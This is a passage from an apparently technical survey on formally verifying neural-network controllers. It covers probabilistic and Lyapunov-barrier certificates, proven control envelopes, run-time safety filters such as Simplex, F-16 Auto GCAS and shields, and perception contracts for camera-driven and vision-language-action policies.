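The certificates described so far assume either no disturbances or the worst case within a stated set. If disturbances are random and the engineer knows their distribution, a supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of failure instead. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

Suppose a car's spare following distance grows by 1 m at each step with probability 0.6 and shrinks by 1 m with probability 0.4, and the car is unsafe if it reaches zero. Let V = (2/3)^m when m metres are left. The expected next value is

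0.6 × (2/3)V + 0.4 × (3/2)V = 0.4V + 0.6V = V,

so V never rises on average. V is 1 in the unsafe state and about 0.017 with 10 m to spare. If the probability of ever reaching zero were more than 1.7%, those runs alone would lift the average of V above its starting value, which is impossible. The failure probability is therefore at most 1.7% for unlimited time, and starting with 20 m reduces it to 0.03%.

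Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger used the learner-verifier loop to train neural networks as such certificates. In one version, V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at each step. These conditions guarantee that, with probability at least p, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state. For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 at every unsafe state.

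The verifier checks that the certificate's expected value decreases at each point of a grid, by a large enough margin to cover the states in between. With 1,000 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs a million checks and a four-dimensional system needs a trillion.

Sometimes no certificate exists. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at every step and takes ten steps per second, it will fail about once every 28 hours on average, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. A useful bound then requires either a task that ends or a margin that tends to grow, as in the example.

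### Docking a spacecraft

The docking task from the previous section, in which a spacecraft must approach another without exceeding a speed limit, shows how much the form of a certificate matters. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on a version with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity.

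The spacecraft's distance to the target didn't decrease at every step, so it couldn't serve as a Lyapunov function. With k-induction, the distance only has to decrease within k steps. They proved that from any state in the region, after some number of steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a small amount. If the distance never fell, the speed would keep falling until it became negative, which is impossible, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer.

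Together, the 71 subregions covered positions up to 25 m from the target and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The required k ranged from 1 to 12. Half the subregions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the average implies a total of nearly four hours.

To make this possible, they shrank the network from 256 neurons per layer to 20 and changed its reward. The original network had counterexamples for every k they tried, including a trajectory that headed steadily away from the target before turning round. The proof for the new network doesn't show that the spacecraft docks, because docking also requires it to keep approaching once it has started. Mandal and colleagues leave proving that to future work. Their argument also assumes that the spacecraft stays in the region they checked.

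Mandal and colleagues proved both docking and obedience to the speed limit with a neural Lyapunov-barrier certificate. They trained the certificate and the controller together and retrained both on every counterexample that the network verifier Marabou found. The certificate is a function V that serves as both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. V is at most β at every starting state and above β at every unsafe state. Outside the docking region, V falls by at least ε per step wherever it is at most β, so it can never rise to an unsafe state's value. If V is never below γ, docking takes at most about (β − γ)/ε steps, or 1,000 steps if β is 1, γ is 0 and ε is 0.001.

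Their three attempts at reachability analysis on the same task all failed. In one, they divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could reach from each. However small they made the cells, the resulting map contained loops and exits, at least some of which matched no real trajectory.

### Proving the rule before checking the network

A learned certificate is a network, so the verifier has more to analyse. An engineer who understands the physics can instead work out a rule, called a control envelope, that specifies which actions are safe in each state. The engineer can prove the rule correct once and check any number of networks against it.

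Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a car that follows another on a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. For a stationary obstacle and brakes that always deliver 5 m/s², their envelope permits braking at rate a until the next decision, at most T seconds later, only if

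h > (1 − a/5) × (vT − aT²/2).

The second factor is the distance the car covers before that decision. At 20 m/s with T = 0.1 s, coasting requires a margin of more than 2 m, and braking at 4 m/s² requires about 0.4 m. The full envelope also covers brakes and reaction times that vary within limits, and a moving lead car that may brake fully at any moment. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about three minutes, but people had to devise them.

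VerSAILLE, a method by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns an envelope into a single-step property of a network. In every state from which the car can still avoid a collision, the network must choose an action that the envelope permits. A network with this property is safe for unlimited time. The property contains nonlinear terms such as v²/10, which most network verifiers don't accept, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which does.

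Two networks were trained in a highway simulator. The first trained in traffic that rarely braked hard. For the second, other cars began emergency stops in 15% of control rounds, and most training runs started in situations where a collision was avoidable.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of unsafe decisions that NCubeV found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
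| Time to list them all | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes reproduced from them in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced from them behind a hard-braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

By the rule of three, the second network's crash-free test supports a crash rate below 0.3% for starts like those tested. But the verifier found thousands of starts from which the network does crash. The counts don't show which network is more dangerous, because the regions differ in size and the second check included up to five cars.

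In 2026 an antibiotic-dosing controller became another example of the same division of labour. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the infection. In *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has to satisfy

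current concentration + peak rise from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

If the limit is 20 units and the current level is 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Marabou checks this condition for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges. The proof assistant Rocq then checks a proof, by induction over doses, that the total never exceeds the limit. The induction works because each dose peaks before the next is given, so the contribution of earlier doses can only fall while the new one rises.

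The body model is deliberately simplified and treats the patient as a single well-mixed volume. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. As written, the theorem's running total also leaves out any drug that was in the blood before the first dose. This is probably easy to fix, because the amount of that earlier drug only declines.

The property does not guarantee that the treatment works. A network that gave every patient a negligible dose would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections.

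### Replacing the network with something simpler

If a network is too hard to verify, an engineer can try to copy its behaviour into a simpler policy. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which extracts a decision tree that leads to an action through a sequence of questions such as "is the gap below 42 m?"

VIPER is a form of DAgger in which the trained network acts as the expert. Unlike a human expert, a network can label any number of states, which removes one of DAgger's main difficulties. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do serious harm, such as 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The extracted trees matched the original networks on simplified versions of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses at simplified Pong and that another keeps the pole stable.

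How much performance a tree loses depends on how well it can represent the task. Each question usually concerns one variable, so a tree has to approximate a curve such as v²/10 + 0.1v with steps, which make the car overcautious, as a network verifier's boxes do. Narrowing the steps from 2 m/s to 0.2 m/s cuts the largest error from 7.8 m to about 0.8 m but needs ten times as many branches. In a system with many variables that all matter, a tree small enough to verify may perform much worse than the network. The proof applies only to the tree, so the engineer has to deploy the tree even if it performs worse.

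### When the plant model is wrong

The unlimited-time guarantee applies to the system in the plant model, so a certificate depends on that model as much as a reachability proof does. If the car's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, a car that starts with h = 0 at 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. With these weaker brakes, the barrier function d − v²/9 would have been valid.

A certificate with some slack can tolerate a bounded model error. Suppose V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, and the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most e. The real V can then exceed the predicted V by at most L × e, so if the certified decrease is larger than this, V also decreases in the real system. For the cruise controller, where V is the size of the speed error, this gives the same limit of 25e as in the previous section.

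*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) applies this idea to a plant model that is itself a network trained on measurements. To bound the model's error between measurements, the paper uses the error at the nearest measurement and limits on how fast the real and modelled dynamics can vary. The limit for the real dynamics must be assumed.

A model can also be wrong in ways that no error margin covers. In Prebet and colleagues' study, the driving networks that came with the simulator had a "brake" action that, according to the written specification, slowed the car. In the simulator, it only lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. Because the safety proof followed the specification, it didn't apply to these networks, and Prebet and colleagues had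 to train their own with direct control of the brakes.

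## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

All the proofs so far required analysing the learned policy or a simpler substitute. A safety filter makes this unnecessary. It sits between the policy and the plant, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that could make a violation unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists many names under which engineers have reinvented the idea, including "active safety", "sandboxing" and "emergency braking".

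The proof that a filter works requires no assumptions about the policy. Suppose an engineer has found a set S of safe states, and a backup controller that keeps the system in S from any state in S. At each step, the filter predicts the next state under the policy's action. If that state is in S, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's action, which leads to a state in S. Either way, the next state is in S, so the same argument applies at the next step. A system that starts in S therefore never leaves it, even if the policy picks its actions at random.

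The engineer still has to verify the backup controller, the model that predicts the next state, and S. But this work doesn't grow with the size of the policy, and as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the engineer can retrain the policy without repeating the verification.

### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed in the 1990s. It switches between a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified and a simple one that has. ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft builds on this design.

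For the braking car, S is the viability kernel, d ≥ v²/10, and the backup controller brakes fully. Suppose the policy can now accelerate as well as brake, and the car is doing 20 m/s with 42 m to go. The filter looks one step of 0.1 s ahead:

| Proposed action | Next gap | Next speed | Distance needed to stop | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 39.995 m | 20.1 m/s | 40.401 m | Override |
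| Coast | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Allow |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 40.01 m | 19.8 m/s | 39.204 m | Allow |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40.025 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.025 m | Allow |

Coasting uses up the whole margin, so from then on the filter allows only full braking. The car stops exactly at the obstacle, which is why a real filter would keep a buffer.

Such abrupt switching can wear out brakes and alarm passengers. If the filter returns control as soon as the policy's action is acceptable, the car may also alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A "latched" filter avoids this by keeping the backup controller active until a separate condition holds, such as a much larger gap.

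Few systems have a formula for S as simple as the car's. Without one, the filter can simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state. It accepts the policy's action if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a small set of states that the engineer already knows to be safe. A car could end at a standstill, an aeroplane in a holding circle, and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Simulation adapts easily to new surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the backup manoeuvre gets longer.

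With this approach, even the backup controller can be unverified. If it fails to produce a new safe plan, the filter carries out the last plan that passed the check.

### Filters in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a filter of this kind to protect human pilots in the F-16 since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path comes too close to the ground on a digital terrain map, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

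In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Nobody can verify a human pilot, so this rescue relied on the same principle as a filter for a neural network. The rescue doesn't establish how often the system fails. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than most filters, because the ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and a single manoeuvre is usually enough.

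The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots would switch off a system that intervened needlessly, and one pilot thought a single false alarm would be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

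Auto GCAS doesn't intervene during landing, aerial refuelling or very slow flight, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

Software trained by machine learning has also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental flight software. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that the software had flown the aircraft in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the programme's 21 test flights are far too few to show how rarely the software fails, and having a pilot ready to take over does not prove that the system is safe.

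### Shields computed from a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can find S automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call the resulting filter a shield. They treat finding S as a game in which the environment decides what happens next, the controller responds with an action, and the controller loses if the system ever violates the specification.

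The algorithm starts with every state that satisfies the specification. It removes the states from which the environment can force the system out of the set whatever the controller does, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form S. The shield allows an action only if every outcome possible under the model lies in S.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never run dry or fill up. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. At 3 litres, closing the valve could empty the tank in three seconds, so the shield keeps it open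 until the level reaches 4 litres.

The game for this tank has 602 states. Between the two limits, a learning algorithm can operate the valve freely to save energy. The shield needs no model of how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because energy use doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

The shield interferes as little as its model permits, forbidding an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could then make a violation unavoidable. But the model has to be small. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), the computation needed to construct the shield grows exponentially with the number of states. That rules out dividing a drone's twelve-dimensional state space finely.

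### Making the smallest correction

A switch to the backup controller discards the policy's action altogether. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section. For the braking car, it solves this problem at every step:

minimise (a − proposed a)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −h

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s². If the margin h is 16 m or more, the filter leaves this action unchanged. As the margin shrinks below 16 m, the filter raises the braking to the minimum the condition requires, reaching full braking when the margin is zero.

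The braking therefore increases gradually, but the filter has to intervene earlier. If the policy keeps coasting at 20 m/s, the Simplex filter intervenes only once the gap is below 42 m, while the barrier filter starts braking just below 60 m. Hobbs and colleagues found a small difference of the same kind when they simulated both designs on a car approaching a wall. A looser barrier condition reduces the difference but makes the intervention more sudden.

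If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as a braking rate does, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly even with several actions and constraints. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to control a group of small robots, uses such a filter to prevent collisions, so its staff don't have to check every upload.

A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead of using a barrier function. At each step, an optimiser searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe and brings it to a terminal set, where it can remain safe indefinitely. The first action must be as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The filter applies that action and then plans again. If the optimiser finds no new plan, the filter continues with the previous one, which still keeps the system safe if the model is accurate.

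For the car at 42 m, one such plan is to coast for one step and then brake fully for 40 steps to a standstill. A filter that plans only 20 steps ahead can't find this plan. In that time the car can lose at most 10 m/s, so no plan that starts at 20 m/s ends at a standstill, even with 500 m of empty road ahead. The engineer must either extend the horizon or enlarge the terminal set, for example to all states with d ≥ v²/10, but enlarging the set brings back the problem of finding S. With moving obstacles, the terminal set also changes with time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee.

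### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the largest possible S for systems with continuous states. Let V(x) be the smallest gap that will ever occur from state x onwards if the controller makes the best possible choices and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. V satisfies

V(x) = the smaller of (the gap at x) and (max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next state)).

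A computer can start with V equal to the gap and apply this formula repeatedly until the values settle. S is then the set of states where V is at least zero, and the backup controller picks the action that achieves the maximum.

For the braking car, the smallest future gap is the one left after a full stop, so V = d − v²/10. An engineer would otherwise have to work out this barrier function by hand. If the brakes may be as weak as in the previous section's example, the worst case gives V = d − v²/9.

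However, the computer has to store V on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a system with six state variables needs a trillion values. In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, the two filters that use this method were for a quadrotor moving along a single axis.

### Learned policies with a filter

In simulation, filters have worked well with neural controllers. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues used one for a small rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and can stop in 0.2 m from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. The filter switches to the backup controller if the smallest sensor reading would otherwise fall below the stopping distance plus 0.21 m, which is 0.41 m at top speed. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and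 forth.

While the backup controller drives, the system simulates what the network would have done and retrains it, with a large penalty for any action that would have triggered the switch. The filter intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those interventions.

Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the filter from 1,000 starting positions:

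| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an action the filter would have blocked | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped much less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller in new surroundings. Even after retraining, the network output an unsafe action in nearly 1% of runs, so the rover still needs its filter.

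Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of filter on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five reinforcement learning algorithms. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a backup action or a random safe one. Projection changes it to the nearest safe action. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. All three prevented every violation, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average.

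Both tasks are small enough for the safe set to be computed beforehand, so the ranking may not hold for larger systems. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 publications on such filters, but only a handful of these reported physical experiments.

### Filtering during training or only in use

An engineer can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter active from the start. Adding it afterwards works with any policy, but the corrections may lead to states that were rare in training. For example, if a policy always braked late and hard in training, a barrier filter that starts braking at 60 m will produce combinations of low speed and large gap that the training data barely covered. The policy may then perform poorly, perhaps by stopping far too early, though the safety guarantee still holds.

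Filtering actions during training lets a physical machine explore without accidents, but the policy can become dependent on the filter. For example, a filter might replace every dangerous acceleration with braking. If the learning algorithm then credits the policy with the reward for the safe drive, the reward does not train the policy to stop proposing those accelerations.

Phan and colleagues measured this dependence using an inverted pendulum, training policies with two algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the filter replaced unsafe actions, and the algorithm learned from the replacements. In the other, the algorithm learned from the unsafe proposals, which carried a large penalty, and the backup controller then ended the run safely.

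Each policy ran without corrections from 1,000 starting states, and a run ended at the first unrecoverable action. The policies that had learned from replacements selected such an action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The policies trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without one.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalties improved training. Alshiekh and colleagues caution that a penalty doesn't guarantee a final policy without unsafe actions, so a shield that corrects actions has to stay in place after training.

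### Checking a certificate during operation

Neural certificates can also be checked while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes verifying a barrier function only in the region the system could soon enter, instead of over the whole state space.

Their monitor uses the current state and the limits on the control inputs to compute a set containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If this set includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby surface where the barrier function is zero and checks the barrier condition there. The barrier function is a ReLU network, so it is linear on each piece of this surface, which means each check involves only a small set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor issues a warning, and a fallback can take over.

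Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on 323 simulated runs of one satellite approaching another. Ordinary verification took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and gave no answer within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average while looking up to 20 seconds ahead, well within the 100 ms control interval.

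The largest certificate, with 16 layers, was invalid. The monitor found a fault in 5 of the 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A longer lookahead covers more of the certificate but also includes many states the satellite will never enter. A warning therefore shows that the certificate is wrong for at least one state within the lookahead, not that the satellite is about to violate its limits.

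The guarantee holds only if every check finishes within the control interval, so knowing the average check time isn't enough. Checks also tend to take longer near the boundary of the safe set, where there is least time to react. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback triggered there may come too late.

### When the filter has the wrong state or model

A filter can protect the system only if its estimate of the system's state is accurate enough. Suppose the car's sensor overstates the gap by 3 m. At a reading of 42 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the true gap is 39 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop. No action can prevent the collision, so the guarantee no longer holds. The filter still allows the car to coast for another step, after which it hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s even under full braking.

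If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 3 m, the filter can subtract 3 m from every distance reading, which restores the guarantee. Speed errors need an allowance too, because a reading that is 0.5 m/s too low at 20 m/s understates the stopping distance by about 2 m. If a sensor's errors have no firm limit, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

An error in the plant model has the same effect. If a wet road halves the available braking, a filter based on a dry-road model will intervene far too late. Krasowski and colleagues therefore say that these methods apply only when the model covers everything the real system can do that affects safety. The model can still be coarse. The shield for the water tank uses only upper and lower limits on the flows, which are much easier to establish than an exact model.

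### Overcautious filters and conflicting constraints

Each allowance for error makes the filter more cautious. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 m and the brakes may deliver only 4.5 m/s², the filter must forbid coasting at 20 m/s at distances below 49.4 m, instead of 42 m. If it also has to allow for a wet road at all times, the threshold rises to 85 m. Engineers can reduce this caution by estimating the limits from data as the system runs, but the guarantee then depends on those estimates.

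Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. If a lorry is following the car too closely, full braking avoids the obstacle but causes a collision from behind. An aircraft may have separate filters for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones, and the filters' manoeuvres can conflict. The proof at the start of this section applies only if S accounts for all the constraints together.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle conflicts between safety constraints. An integrated filter searches for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the constraints, but it takes more time and money to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

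A strong disturbance can also push the system out of S. Many systems can return, so engineers often design the backup controller to bring them back. Full braking only keeps the braking car's margin constant, so the car cannot return to S and the filter can only reduce the speed of the impact.

The fallback may be unsafe in some surroundings. Stopping works on a test track, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the specification so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count as violations. A guarantee that the car meets this weaker specification mainly means that it won't be at fault in a collision, so its passengers can still be hurt.

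A filter also adds hardware and software that can fail. For example, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so separate monitors check the system's inputs. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a filter where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Hazards outside the specification

A filter prevents only the failures its designers specified. Phan and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The controller can't withdraw an excessive dose, so the backup controller switches off the pump. The filter intervenes before blood glucose can fall below 4 mmol/L.

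The safe range also has an upper limit, 11 mmol/L, which the filter doesn't enforce. A policy that never gave insulin would never trigger the filter, even if the patient's glucose stayed dangerously high. Enforcing both limits would require a different backup controller, since switching off the pump doesn't lower glucose.

The filter also protects only against hazards that have been detected. If a car's camera software misses an obstacle, the filter can't check the distance to it and will let the car accelerate towards it, unless a separate detector flags the image as unfamiliar.

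## Policies driven by cameras and language

In the closed-loop proofs so far, the policy received a few numbers, such as a gap and a speed. Many robots and cars act on camera images instead, and some also take instructions in ordinary language. These inputs create two obstacles that faster computers alone don't remove.

To verify that a car brakes for pedestrians, an engineer would have to define the set of images that show a pedestrian. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody has a formula that separates the images with a pedestrian from those without. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that even "all images with a car five metres ahead" isn't a precise set, because an image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Network verification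 often avoids the problem by covering only slight changes to each pixel of one photograph, which don't include fog or a pedestrian in a different coat.

A closed-loop proof also needs a plant model that predicts what the policy will observe after each action. For the braking car, two equations give the next gap and speed, but no equation gives the next camera image.

### A generator in place of the camera

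One partial solution is to replace the camera with a network that generates a plausible image for any given state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a small aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera on its wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error.

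They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives the state and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Its output is the controller's input, so the generator and controller form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier can analyse this combined network in the usual way.

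Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator produced artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which leaves 64% of the original latent space.

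The generator's coverage of the real images was measured by searching for the closest image it could produce to each training image. This search can reveal that a generator never draws the centreline dashes, but it can't reveal a kind of image that is also missing from the training set. Even when the match is close, the controller might respond differently to the two images because of the small difference that remains.

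### Emergency braking from images

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to a car much like the one in the running example. The car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and it makes 20 braking decisions per second using 32-by-32-pixel images from a driving simulator. They divided the states into 10,000 cells and combined up to three control steps into one large network so that the verifier would lose less information between steps. On the taxiing task, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

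For the version with grey images, they proved 2,669 cells safe, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues then tried CLIPPER on the undecided cells. Their image experiments took 120 hours on an H100 graphics processor and settled 1,116 of them. But 1,105 of these needed no analysis of the network, because the modelled car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the network outputs no braking command. From 10 m/s, it stops within about 20 m whatever the camera shows.

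In a follow-up, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the same team settled every remaining cell by combining simulation with several kinds of reachability analysis, including one that works backwards from the collision states. They also verified most of a colour version.

| Source of images | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
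|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Under the plant's constants, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s² in total. At that rate, about 3,300 of the cells contain at least one state from which a crash is unavoidable, so few of the crashes are due to the policy. The car stops without any braking from about 3,770 cells, almost exactly the sum of the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues proved safe and the 1,105 from the no-braking argument. Their proofs therefore probably covered only cells where the images made no difference. The later proof is much more informative because it covers about 2,800 cells in which the car's safety depends on how the network responds to images.

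The proof still covers a narrow set of images. The GAN has four latent variables, each limited to values between −0.01 and 0.01, so it probably generates only slight variations of one image for each distance. The latent variables also have no physical meaning, which makes it hard to tell what conditions the proof covers.

In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues use a generator they call a world model. It has latent variables that stand for physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers every image the model generates under a stated set of conditions. The model has 29,000 parameters, against 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces. Its images are also closer to the simulator's, scoring 0.82 against the GAN's 0.49 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

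But it learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to a real camera. They also replaced the network that estimates distance with a simpler one, because the original uses attention, for which verifiers compute loose bounds. In about ten GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network, which has 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with an attention network the size of the original, which has 1.73 million. The larger network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one.

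### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how far the perception system's estimate may be from the true state. The engineer then proves, without having to describe images, that the closed loop is safe whenever the estimate stays within that limit. For the braking car, the contract might be "the estimated gap is within 3 m of the true gap". The policy can then make the same 3 m allowance that a safety filter makes for sensor error.

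Engineers must still show that the perception system satisfies the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that real perception systems and their dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof, so engineers check this part against recorded data. The overall result combines a proof about the closed loop with a statistical claim about the perception system.

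The statistical claim has to cover a whole approach, because the chance of at least one violation grows with the number of images. If 1% of images violated the contract, independently of each other, 63% of ten-second approaches with 100 images each would contain at least one violation. Engineers therefore have to test complete approaches instead of single images.

A contract can also be limited to certain conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera (6 state variables) and a drone that flies through a series of gates (12 state variables). Its algorithm refines the contract using data and the safety requirement, and identifies conditions in which the aircraft can land safely and others that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator can then forbid landings towards a setting sun.

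If the error varies a lot, one fixed limit makes the car needlessly cautious. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes inferring the range of possible states while the system runs, then choosing the action that suits the riskiest of them. The car would brake for the shortest gap consistent with what it sees. That gap might be 1 m less than the estimate in clear weather and 10 m less in fog.

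### Robot policies with billions of parameters

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations, which is behaviour cloning on a very large scale.

OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has about 7 billion parameters, some 70,000 times as many as the distance network in the colour braking proof and 50 times as many as the largest image classifier in the verification competition. The braking proof also had just two state variables, whereas a kitchen contains dozens of objects that can move, spill or break. Nobody has written a plant model for a kitchen or a precise specification of "put the bowl on the plate". Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes such policies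 useful also seems to limit confidence in them.

Researchers can still test VLAs, and since 2025 they have tested them under controlled changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes one thing at a time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten models it covers and for two newer ones. The figures for w²VLA come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and those for ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026).

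| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | w²VLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 88.6 | 96.8 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 9.8 | 65.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | – | 60.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 79.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
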